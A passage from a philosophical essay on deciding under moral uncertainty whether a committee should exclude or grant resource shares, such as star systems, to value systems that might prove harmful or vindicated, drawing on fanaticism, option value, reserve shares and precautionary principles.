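The committee could avoid comparing stakes by following whichever theory it finds most likely. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this rule My Favorite Theory. In the example, the rule sets the threshold at 25% and gives the suffering-focused theory no influence.

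This rule can give a very different answer if someone merely describes the theories in more detail. Suppose the committee realises that its 90% theory is really a family of ten theories, on which *I* ranges from 2.8 to 3.2, and gives each of them 9% credence. The suffering-focused theory, at 10%, is now the most likely one, so the threshold falls from 25% to 1% even though the committee has learned nothing new about suffering.

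Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories should count as one if we are certain that they will never recommend different actions. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that this makes the problem worse, because almost any two theories recommend different actions in some case. In the book's example, Tracy is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she can't say exactly how much more, so her credence is split among 98 versions of this theory, with 1% each. Ordinary utilitarianism, with 2%, becomes her favourite theory, and under the rule she should do what it recommends.

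A better version of the rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. When the credence in harm is 10%, all ten theories in the family favour inclusion, so the committee would include the system however it divided the family. But this rule still ignores how much is at stake. If the committee had 51% credence in a theory on which *I* is 3 and 49% in one on which *I* is a million, it would keep the threshold at 25%.

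The rule also overlooks compromises. In another example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has 50% credence in a theory on which a chimpanzee's welfare matters and 50% in one on which it doesn't. Two of her options are each permissible on one theory and extremely wrong on the other. Her third option is slightly wrong on both. She should clearly take the third option, although she is certain that it isn't the best one. She will never choose it if she only asks which option is most likely to be right.

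Ranking the theories has a similar weakness. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a proposal for building ethical reasoning into machines, lets designers rank theories so that a lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked one leaves the choice open. This needs no common scale. But if the committee ranked the suffering-focused theory first, the threshold would be 1%, and if it ranked that theory second, the theory would matter only for systems exactly at the 25% threshold.

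### When a tiny credence decides everything

Taking stakes into account creates the problem of fanaticism, in which an extremely unlikely theory controls a decision because its stakes are enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms in time. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room. There is a 50% chance that the left-hand room contains four people, and otherwise it is empty.

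The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory under which going left has a value of −1 and going right −2. It has 1% credence in a theory under which it must save the person it can see, with values of −10,000 for going left and −1,000 for going right. The expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that, under their definition of fanaticism, maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be.

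The same thing can happen with exclusion. Suppose the committee gives one-in-a-million credence to a theory on which *I* is a billion. The expected value of *I* rises from 3 to about 1,003, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. Hardly any group could show that its chance of being harmful was that low, so almost everyone would be excluded.

Fanaticism can also favour inclusion. Suppose the one-in-a-million theory is a religion in which a rite performed by only one sect brings eternal joy to every soul, and *E* is a billion if that sect loses its share. The expected value of *E* is then about 1,001, and the threshold rises to 99.7%, so the committee would have to fund the sect even if it were 99% sure that the sect would build a hell.

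If the committee takes both theories seriously, the threshold is about 50%. If it then doubles its credence in the religion to two in a million, the threshold rises to about 67%. Nobody can reliably tell a credence of one in a million from one of two in a million, so the committee's decision would depend on a number it had practically made up.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, even people who are sure of their moral theory face the problem, because they may find that a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome outweighs everything else.

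Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median value, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. They prove this rule is never fanatical. With credences of 90% and 10%, the median comes from the first theory, so the threshold returns to 25%. But the rule also ignores theories that deserve to be taken seriously. With credences of 51% and 49%, the threshold would still be 25%, whereas averaging the severity of each error across theories would give about 2%.

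They also consider a trimmed mean, which removes the most extreme values before averaging. If the committee removed 5% of its credence from each end, half of the suffering-focused theory's 10% would remain, and the threshold would be about 11%. A theory with one-in-a-million credence would be removed completely. This seems a sensible compromise, although the committee would have to decide how much to trim before seeing which theories would lose influence.

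In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes both fanaticism and the difficulty of comparing theories to how people assign values to options. Makins suggests asking how much someone would want an option if they supposed a theory was true. A committee member who supposed the sect's religion was true might very much want it to survive, but perhaps not a billion times as much as she wants anything else. This would limit the religion's influence, but it would also make the outcome depend on how strongly committee members can want things.

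Another response is to trust a theory less when it requires predictions that nobody can make. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study the effect of adjusting credences separately for each option. Suppose a share is worth 10 on one theory and 2 on another, while exclusion is worth 9 and 1, so both theories favour the share. The first theory needs forecasts of how the group would use its share, so the committee gives it only 10% credence when evaluating the share, but 90% when evaluating exclusion. The second theory gets the remaining credence each time. The share then scores 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 and exclusion scores 8.1 + 0.1 = 8.2, so the committee would exclude the group although both theories favour including it. Szabo and Modgil don't think such reversals are necessarily mistakes, but a group that lost its share this way would have good reason to complain.

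### Choosing the size of a share

The committee can sometimes find a compromise like Susan's third option by giving a value system a small share. How well this works depends on how quickly the good and the harm grow as the share increases.

Suppose the committee thinks a value system is equally likely to be vindicated or harmful. Let *s* be its share, where 1 is a full share. If the system is vindicated, the good it does is √*s*, so a quarter of the resources achieves half the good. If it is harmful, the harm is 3*s*. The expected value is

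0.5√*s* − 1.5*s*

which is highest when √*s* is 1/6, so the best share is 1/36, or about 2.8%. A vindicated system could do a sixth of its potential good with this share, while a harmful one could do only a thirty-sixth of its potential harm. The expected value is about +0.04, compared with 0 for no share and −1 for a full share.

If the good also grows in proportion to the share, a 50% credence in harm gives an expected value of 0.5*s* − 1.5*s* = −*s*, and the system should get nothing. At a 20% credence, the expected value is 0.8*s* − 0.6*s* = +0.2*s*, and the system should get a full share. In this linear case, the system should always get nothing if the credence in harm is above 25% and a full share if it is below.

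With the square-root curve, the best share is (*v*/2*hI*)², capped at a full share, where *v* is the credence that the system would be vindicated and *h* is the credence that it is harmful. The table compares the first theory alone with the average of the two theories. For the group that openly wants eternal punishment, the table has one favourable and one unfavourable pair of credences.

| Value system | *v* | *h* | Best share if *I* = 3 | Best share if *I* = 12.7 |
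|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders of digital minds | 10% | 1% | Full | 15.5% |
| Punishment group, favourable estimate | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.16% |
| Punishment group, unfavourable estimate | 1% | 90% | 0.0003% | 0.00002% |

When *I* is 12.7, an all-or-nothing choice would give the defenders of digital minds nothing. They now get about a sixth of a full share. The disagreement about the threshold is therefore less serious for them, because it now affects only the size of their share.

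But even the punishment group always gets something, because the square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first tiny piece of a share seems worth giving. If a full share were a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.0003% of it would be about 300,000 stars, enough for a great deal of punishment.

This result depends on the harm shrinking with the share. Suppose that any share, however small, lets a harmful group do an extra 0.1 of harm, perhaps because one planet is enough to torment the people it hates most. In the example with equal credences, this lowers the expected value of the best small share from about +0.04 to −0.01, so the system should get nothing. The answer is also all or nothing if the curves are reversed, so that the harm grows with the square root of the share and the good grows in proportion to it. A committee therefore needs to know how much harm a group could do with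 one star as well as with a galaxy.

### Sharing in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the simpler idea of giving each moral theory a percentage of one's resources equal to one's credence in it. In their example, Jane can't decide whether morality requires her to fund local soup kitchens or deworming pills for distant children. They think she should divide her money between the two according to her credences. They say some philanthropists already seem to distribute billions of dollars this way.

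Maximising expected value can lead to the same division. Suppose we must divide a fixed amount of resources between two harmless systems, and we have 90% credence that the first would be vindicated and 10% that the second would. If the value of a share grows with its logarithm, the best division is 90% and 10%. If it grows with the square root, the first system should get about 99%, and if it grows in proportion to the share, the first should get everything. Dividing resources by credence therefore makes sense if the value of extra resources falls quickly as a share grows.

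But a proportional division does not account for the harm that a system would do if it were wrong. It can also waste resources, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show with a second example. Jane is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create more people and a theory on which it is bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, her donations cancel out. On both theories, it would be better to spend the money on bed nets that protect children from malaria. Similarly, two groups might spend their shares undoing each other's work.

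Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore recommend imagining a negotiation between representatives of the theories, much as in the moral parliament. They argue that this avoids both fanaticism and the need to compare stakes across theories. But the fanatics in Cederborg's imaginary parliament could take everything from the other 99%, who feared what would happen without a deal. The rules of the negotiation would have to prevent this.

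### Views that cost little to satisfy

A small share helps most if a value system needs few resources. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the everyday example of Rebecca, who doesn't know whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. If she can live a life with nearly the maximum of both, giving up just one cocktail and one morning of contemplation, she should obviously choose it.

Dividing the universe could allow similar bargains. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. People who think that value increases in proportion to resources would lose about one part in 20 billion of the possible value by giving up one galaxy. People who think there is a low limit on how good the future can be might get 80% of what they hope for from a happy society around a single star. Forethought therefore recommends giving at least a small fraction of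 all resources to such easily satisfied views.

The recommendation holds even if such a view is very unlikely to be correct. Suppose the committee gives it only a 1% chance of being correct and considers it harmful otherwise. With one galaxy, the group that holds the view would achieve 0.8 of its potential good. If the harm is proportional to resources and would be 100 with all 20 billion galaxies, giving the group one galaxy would cause 0.000000005 of harm. The expected good, 0.008, is more than a million times the expected harm.

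But people who are easily satisfied may also be the least willing to tolerate harm elsewhere. Suppose someone puts equally low limits on how good and how bad the future can be, and counts the good and the bad separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, for this person, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things would prevent the future from achieving most of its possible value. That is roughly one star's resources, since about 10²² stars are within reach. This person would be happy with a single solar system but would strongly object to giving the punishment group one too.

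## Which of the two errors can be undone?

So far, we have assumed that the committee must decide once and for all. If it can return to the question after learning more, it should worry less about mistakes it can correct and more about those it can't. Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion can both be partly corrected, but the reasons they can't be fully corrected differ.

### Letting an excluded system back in

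Reversing an exclusion requires giving resources to people who will use them for the excluded aims. A committee can prepare for this by setting aside a reserve share of resources for an excluded value system in case reflection later vindicates it.

The committee has to set the reserve aside before it divides everything else. If settlers have taken every star system and can defend what they hold, nobody will be able to give a thousand systems to a view the committee rejected centuries earlier. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, which would in effect put everyone's share in reserve.

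Losing the original believers would matter less than losing the resources. A vindicated view is one that careful reflection supports, so other people might arrive at it later. No Cathars were left to claim a reserve after 1350, but anyone who later came to the same beliefs could have claimed one.

Exclusion would be worse if nobody could come to believe the view again. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations whose elders don't press existing views on them too hard. A society that designed every new mind to share its own values might never again produce anyone drawn to the excluded view. Letting believers preach and raise children, and keeping good records of their arguments, would guard against this and take almost no resources compared with a galaxy.

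### Taking a share back

How easily a committee can take back a share depends on what the share consists of. If a group receives a yearly income, whoever pays it can stop. If the group has launched probes at nearly the speed of light, no ship sent later could overtake them. A radio message could arrive soon after the probes, and in Forethought's sketch the probes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. But taking back a star would still depend on the settlers obeying an instruction to give it up.

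A group might also make its share permanent without leaving Earth. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who can count on ten years in power and use them to secure the next twenty, then the forty after that. A group with a provisional share would have the same reason to use part of it to make the share permanent. Even a harmless group would have this reason, because keeping a share helps with almost any aim.

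Wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion can both cause suffering that can't be undone. If a value system is wrongly included, even a successful recall can't cancel what its victims have already suffered. But as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Suppose the committee excludes the defenders of digital minds for a century, and the minds suffer throughout because nobody bargains for them. Giving the defenders a share afterwards would not cancel that suffering either.

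The two errors differ most clearly in reversibility when exclusion only leaves resources unused. A galaxy that stays empty for a century can still flourish afterwards, but a century of torture can't be undone. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and how far people could reverse them by trying. By both measures, leaving a galaxy empty is highly reversible, while letting a hostile group have its own star system is not.

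### What a delay is worth

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to the loss of natural environments, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied it to a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if he doesn't mind risk.

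OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting to learn more, using the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Someone who waits to find out can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, for an average of 230. The extra 40 comes from being able to act on what they learn.

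Waiting can be worthwhile even when the irreversible option looks much better on average. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, consider a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. With partly invented figures, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. But because the plant might turn out to be worth more than the development, keeping the choice open has an option value of $328 million. Developing the land now makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

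Option value doesn't always matter much. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Delay also gains nothing if nobody will ever learn more.

### A decision in two periods

Suppose a value system is equally likely to be harmful or to be vindicated. As before, giving it its full share is worth −3 if it is harmful and +1 if it is vindicated, and excluding it is worth 0. Suppose also that the future has two periods, the first with 10% of all the value at stake and the second with 90%, and that the committee reviews its decision between them.

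A permanent share is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, and permanent exclusion is worth 0. Suppose instead that the committee grants a provisional share, learns the truth at the review, and takes the share back if the system is harmful. The first period is worth 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. The system keeps its share in the second period only if it is vindicated, so that period is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. The total is 0.35.

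With a reserve share, the system gets nothing in the first period and receives the resources later only if the review vindicates it. The reserve share avoids the loss of 0.1 and is worth the full 0.45.

The review might also make mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time, whichever kind of system it is judging, the second period is worth

0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 3) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

| Policy | Perfect review | Review right 80% of the time |
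|---|---|---|
| Permanent share | −1 | −1 |
| Permanent exclusion | 0 | 0 |
| Provisional share, then review | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Reserve share, then review | 0.45 | 0.09 |

If the review's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, the reserve loses four-fifths of its value, because some harmful systems then pass, and each does three times as much harm as a vindicated system does good. At 75% accuracy, the reserve is worth nothing. A system that passed would still have a 25% chance of being harmful, which is exactly the exclusion threshold, so the committee would gain nothing by releasing the system's share. If the review were less accurate than that, the committee should ignore it and keep the system excluded.

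### How the threshold moves

At the even odds in this example, waiting is the better choice. At other odds, the exclusion threshold depends heavily on which decisions the committee can reverse. The table assumes that the review will reveal the truth.

| What the committee can reverse | Withhold the share for now if the credence in harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Neither exclusion nor inclusion | 25% |
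| Exclusion only | 3.2% |
| Inclusion only | 77% |
| Both | 25% |

If only exclusion is reversible, the committee should wait before funding a system with a 20% chance of being harmful, even though a permanent share for it would be worth +0.2. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to break down the value of waiting in such cases. If the committee learned nothing, it could still fund the system in the second period, which would be worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If it learned the truth, it would fund the system only in the 80% of cases where that was right, which would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The difference, 0.54, is the value of learning. Funding the system now would make sense only if it were worth more than 0.72, but it is worth 0.2.

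If only inclusion is reversible, the committee should fund a system that is 70% likely to be harmful, because excluding it would permanently rule out a system that has a 30% chance of being right. If both decisions are reversible, the 25% threshold applies again, but only until the review.

In practice, the committee may not know whether it can reverse a decision. Suppose there is a 26% chance that a harmful system entrenches itself during the first period and can't be removed. At even odds, this eliminates the value of a provisional share, even with a perfect review. If there is instead a 26% chance that the reserve disappears before the review, its value only falls from 0.45 to 0.33. The loss is smaller because losing the reserve at worst makes an exclusion permanent, while a failed recall leaves a harmful system in place.

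The earlier estimates for the defenders of digital minds and the group that openly wants eternal punishment give three more cases. In each, the system may also be mistaken but harmless. The review is again perfect, and recall always works.

| Value system | Vindicated | Harmful | Permanent share | Provisional share | Reserve share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders of digital minds | 10% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
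| Punishment group, favourable estimate | 10% | 10% | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Punishment group, unfavourable estimate | 1% | 90% | −2.69 | −0.26 | 0.009 |

The defenders do best with a provisional share, and the punishment group does best with a reserve. On the unfavourable estimate, though, the group's reserve has very little value, and it has that value only if the review is right more than 99.6% of the time. With a less accurate review, the committee could not safely act on a favourable result. A committee with limited resources to hold back should probably use them for other excluded views.

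### When waiting is expensive or teaches nothing

In the example, waiting loses at most 10% of the value a vindicated system could produce. If the first period carried half of all value and only exclusion were reversible, the committee should fund a system permanently whenever its credence in harm was below 14%, rather than below 3.2%. Waiting could lose all the value of a vindicated system if star systems went to whoever arrived first and the committee had reserved none.

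Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate change. Delaying emissions cuts avoids spending that might turn out to be wasted, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Defenders of digital minds could make the same argument against excluding their values, if the minds they want to protect already exist.

The calculation also assumes that the committee will learn the same amount whether or not it grants a share. Fisher and Hanemann make the same assumption about the forest plant, since botanists can study a wild species without anyone clearing its habitat. But a committee might learn what a group really wants only by watching how the group uses resources. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can fail when only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and gives the release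 of genetically modified organisms as an example.

If the committee learns nothing about a system while holding it in reserve, the reserve is worth 0 at even odds, while a provisional share that reveals the truth is still worth 0.35. A small trial might do better than either. If the system gets a hundredth of a full share and the harm shrinks in proportion to the share, the expected loss in the first period would be 0.001 and the total value would be 0.449. This works only if the group behaves during the trial as it would afterwards.

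Fisher and Hanemann prove, for all-or-nothing choices only, that the prospect of learning makes immediate development less attractive. A committee choosing among shares of many sizes would have to check whether the same result holds in its own case.

### Who keeps the reserve?

Someone has to look after the reserve, possibly for centuries, and the obvious candidates are the people who excluded the system. They may have reasons not to release it. One example is the committee member who would gain something he values at 0.6 from a rival's exclusion. After a favourable review that is right 80% of the time, the rival is still 20% likely to be harmful, so its share is worth +0.2. He would still withhold the share, so the reserve would be worth nothing to the world.

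Honest keepers would still face pressure to spend the reserve. There will always be a war, a disaster or a promising project that seems more urgent than saving resources for a view most people think is wrong. If there is a 1% chance each year that the keepers give in and spend it all, the reserve has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 90%. The keepers could lend the resources out for harmless uses in the meantime, but it might be hard to get them back.

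The people who review the exclusion will also have grown up in a world shaped by it. They may never have met anyone who held the excluded view, and may know it mainly from the arguments against it. Forethought worries that people who can edit their own minds will face social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views their community finds unacceptable. It also imagines people arranging never to hear moral arguments that might change their minds. Such people would uphold the exclusion regardless of the arguments for reversing it.

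Suppose the reviewers still recognise 80% of harmful systems but only 50% of those that deserve vindication. If a system is equally likely to be either before review, one that passes is about 29% likely to be harmful. That is above the threshold, so the committee should not release the reserve even after a favourable verdict. The exclusion therefore becomes permanent, even though the resources are still there and nobody has broken a rule.

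A provisional share could bias the review in the other direction, because the group could spend it on winning over the reviewers. One precaution against both problems is to get separate reviews from several communities that have different beliefs and no stake in the result. MacAskill proposes something broader, a "viatopia", which is a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would plausibly keep many moral views alive and make its major decisions through careful reflection. Its reviewers would be more likely to have met someone who held the view they were judging.

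A committee also has to decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. Forethought recommends that major treaties on digital rights and space resources include reauthorisation clauses, so that they expire unless people renew them. If the committee is too divided or distracted to renew anything, a harmful system loses its resources when its share expires but gains them when its exclusion expires. Applying the same clause to shares and exclusions would therefore not treat the two errors alike.

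### Would any allocation last?

Forethought considers holdings in other star systems and laws enforced by AGI the two arrangements most likely to last. The holdings are the main reason to doubt that a committee could take back a share in space. AGI-enforced laws could help a harmful group hold on to its share, but they could also help a committee guard a reserve and release it only under certain conditions. No later government could then spend the reserve on a war.

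However, people alive at the time of the exclusion would have to set the conditions, which would bind everyone who came later. Schliesser raises this kind of objection to MacAskill's work in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), complaining that MacAskill presumes to legislate for humanity without authority from the living or any possible consent from future people. A committee that left the conditions vague would avoid some of this objection, but it would also leave more room for biased keepers.

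Many people doubt that anything would last as long as Forethought imagines. Civilisation has always changed, and few states or creeds have survived for even a few thousand years. Commenting on Schliesser's post, one reader accepts that bad political systems can be very stable but denies that this shows they could last "forever". Another finds it suspicious, and rather narcissistic, to think that values have been malleable until now but will soon be fixed for millions of years.

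Forethought replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. It argues that technology could remove the main causes of past change, such as death and foreign rivals. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the past, but it doesn't rule out new sources of change. Forethought's MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by only about a third this century.

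The risk of lock-in is often a reason to wait here. If a share might become permanent, the committee has reason to hold it in reserve until it knows more. One of Schliesser's readers, by contrast, suspects that lock-in is a device for explaining why we can't wait for more information.

The doubts also apply to the reserve, because if it has to last for centuries, it needs an institution that lasts as long. If nobody can make a harmful group's holdings permanent, it may be equally hard to keep a promise to an excluded group.

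Suppose there is a 50% chance that the committee's decision will have no effect after the first period. With even odds and a perfect review, a permanent share is then worth −0.1 − 0.45 = −0.55, a provisional share 0.125 and a reserve 0.225. The order is the same as before, with less at stake. If the decision is certain to have no effect after the first period, the reserve is worth nothing, but giving the system a share is still worth −0.1, because its victims would suffer in the first period.

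## Does precaution favour excluding or including?

Like the earlier arguments, the case for waiting depends on rough credences. The credence that a group openly seeking eternal punishment is harmful ranged from 10% to over 90%. A committee that doesn't trust such numbers might prefer a rule that doesn't use them, or might simply choose to be cautious. If it considered only the suffering that inclusion could cause, either approach would probably lead it to exclude any group that could build a hell. But exclusion can also cause vast suffering, and counting that possibility can make the same approaches favour giving the group a share.

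### Two rules that ignore probabilities

Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, one chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much better one could have done by choosing differently. As before, giving a value system a share is worth +1 if the system would be vindicated and −3 if it is harmful, and excluding it is worth 0.

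| | Vindicated | Harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | +1 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Exclude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A committee following either rule would exclude the system even if the system had only a one in a million chance of being harmful.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. If the lake dies anyway, the total loss is 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if the chemical works, doing nothing is 7 worse than adding it, whereas adding it is never more than 5 worse than doing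 nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, because precaution means avoiding the worst. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

Neither rule is sensible in general. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions because it ignores probabilities. In his example, a New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires choosing the job at home, however safe flying is.

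### When maximin makes sense

Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. But Rawls also thought the rule was suitable only under special conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted them in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), adding the last of the four below. On his account, people should use maximin when:

1. They can't estimate the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
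2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The punishment group seems to fit too, since the estimates are insecure, a hell would be unacceptable, and the group says it wants to create one. It is less certain that the case meets the second condition. A committee member who would be content with one happy solar system loses little if the group gets nothing, but someone who thinks each extra galaxy adds as much value as the last cares a great deal about what an excluded view might have achieved.

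In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks, many other rules would lead to the same choice. The easy case therefore doesn't show which rule to follow when the precaution has serious dangers of its own.

### When exclusion causes the suffering

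Suppose the excluded value system might be the only one that would notice and stop the suffering of beings whom everyone else ignores. The few hundred defenders of digital minds are obvious candidates. In this sole-rescuer case, excluding the system is worth −10 because the suffering continues, and including it is worth 0 because the suffering stops. This form of wrongful exclusion is far worse than losing the +1.

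| | Vindicated | Harmful | Sole rescuer | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | +1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Exclude | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Both rules now favour including the system, however unlikely the sole-rescuer case is. A committee that maximised expected value would weight the case by its probability. If the case accounts for a tenth of the credence that the system isn't harmful, the average loss from wrongful exclusion rises from 1 to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and the exclusion threshold rises from 25% to 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. If it accounts for only a millionth, the threshold rises to 25.0002%.

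Someone who wanted the system excluded could reverse both rules' verdicts again by imagining a way for it to do 11 units of harm. A committee that followed either rule would end up siding with whoever imagined the greatest harm.

Gardiner's conditions would prevent this, because maximin no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. The best it can guarantee is −3, which is a hell. His principle therefore does not apply, and the committee has to decide some other way.

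### Does precaution forbid every option?

The precautionary principle became prominent through environmental policy, partly because governments had waited too long for proof that substances such as asbestos were dangerous. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

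Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks forbids every option. Suppose a value system might be the only one to protect some beings, but might also be harmful. A committee that refused to do anything that might cause vast suffering could neither include it nor exclude it. Waiting would not help, because the ignored beings might suffer in the meantime.

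The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a rule that shows when this happens. Under it, the committee strikes out any option that has some chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed level. If the level is −2, the committee strikes out both inclusion and exclusion, so no option remains. At −5 it strikes out only exclusion, and at −11 it strikes out neither. Maximin can't paralyse the committee this way, because it only compares the options with one another. Sunstein's charge is therefore strongest against principles that treat certain risks as absolutely unacceptable.

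Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. A committee could easily make the same mistakes. Its members can picture a prison full of screaming people much more easily than the suffering of machines that never complain. Leaving a group without a share may also look like doing nothing, even though the committee will give the resources to someone else. A group that wants its rival's galaxies could also invoke precaution for its own benefit, as Sunstein says European farmers do against American competitors who grow more genetically modified crops.

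The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. According to Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel supports the second point with history, finding many long and costly delays in dealing with environmental problems but few rushes into seriously harmful regulation. Leaning towards precaution would then correct a known bias towards delay.

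The history of value systems is more mixed. Fanatics were responsible for most of the worst atrocities since 1800, but slavery lasted for thousands of years partly because the people in power ignored anyone who objected. Boyer also points out that Steel's historical evidence concerns only health and the environment, although Steel applies his principle to subjects such as pre-emptive war. Using the principle to exclude value systems would require separate evidence that societies usually exclude too few.

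### Ignoring far-fetched scenarios

A common reply to Sunstein is that a danger should count only if it is plausible enough. This would rule out the one-in-a-million religion whose rite brings eternal joy to every soul, and most of the horrors people might invent to win an argument. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and analogy, which a committee can assess without knowing exact probabilities.

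Steel thinks a minimum is not enough, because the dangers of the precaution may pass it too. Consider the punishment group on the unfavourable estimate, with a 90% credence that it is harmful and a 1% credence that it would be vindicated. Suppose that it would be a sole rescuer if it were vindicated. If the committee counts every scenario with a credence above 0.5%, both dangers count, and under maximin the group gets a share. The expected value of that choice, compared with exclusion, is

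0.01 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

If the committee raises the minimum to 2%, the sole-rescuer case disappears and the group gets nothing. As with the one-in-a-million religion, the decision would depend on a difference too small for anyone to measure.

Asking for plausibility is still useful because it forces people to explain their scenarios. A group that claims to be a sole rescuer should be able to say which beings it would help, why they might be suffering, and why nobody else would notice. The last is often the hardest to explain. For example, if a dozen other groups with shares also care about digital minds, excluding this group is unlikely to leave those minds without help.

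### Testing a precaution against itself

Steel's own answer to Sunstein is a requirement he calls consistency. Each version of the precautionary principle combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a response. A version can justify a precaution only if it doesn't also recommend against it. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If the dangers of a pre-emptive war meet the same standards of harm and evidence as the threat the war is meant to remove, the principle can't justify the war.

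To find a suitable version, Steel would first choose a safety target and define the harm as missing it. He would then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. He prefers to state that standard in words, such as a "scientifically plausible mechanism", but numbers make it easier to see how the procedure would work here.

Suppose the harm is any outcome of −3 or worse. For the punishment group, a standard of 0.5% would rule out both giving it a share and excluding it. A standard just above 1% rules out only giving it a share, so the committee can exclude it. For the defenders of digital minds, suppose the credence is 10% that they are sole rescuers and 1% that they are harmful. The same standard then rules out only excluding them, so they get a share. Both results seem right.

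But this procedure compares only how likely the two harms are, not how bad they are (−10 and −3). If both credences were 10%, no standard would separate the two harms and the principle would favour neither option, although a share would be worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 more than exclusion.

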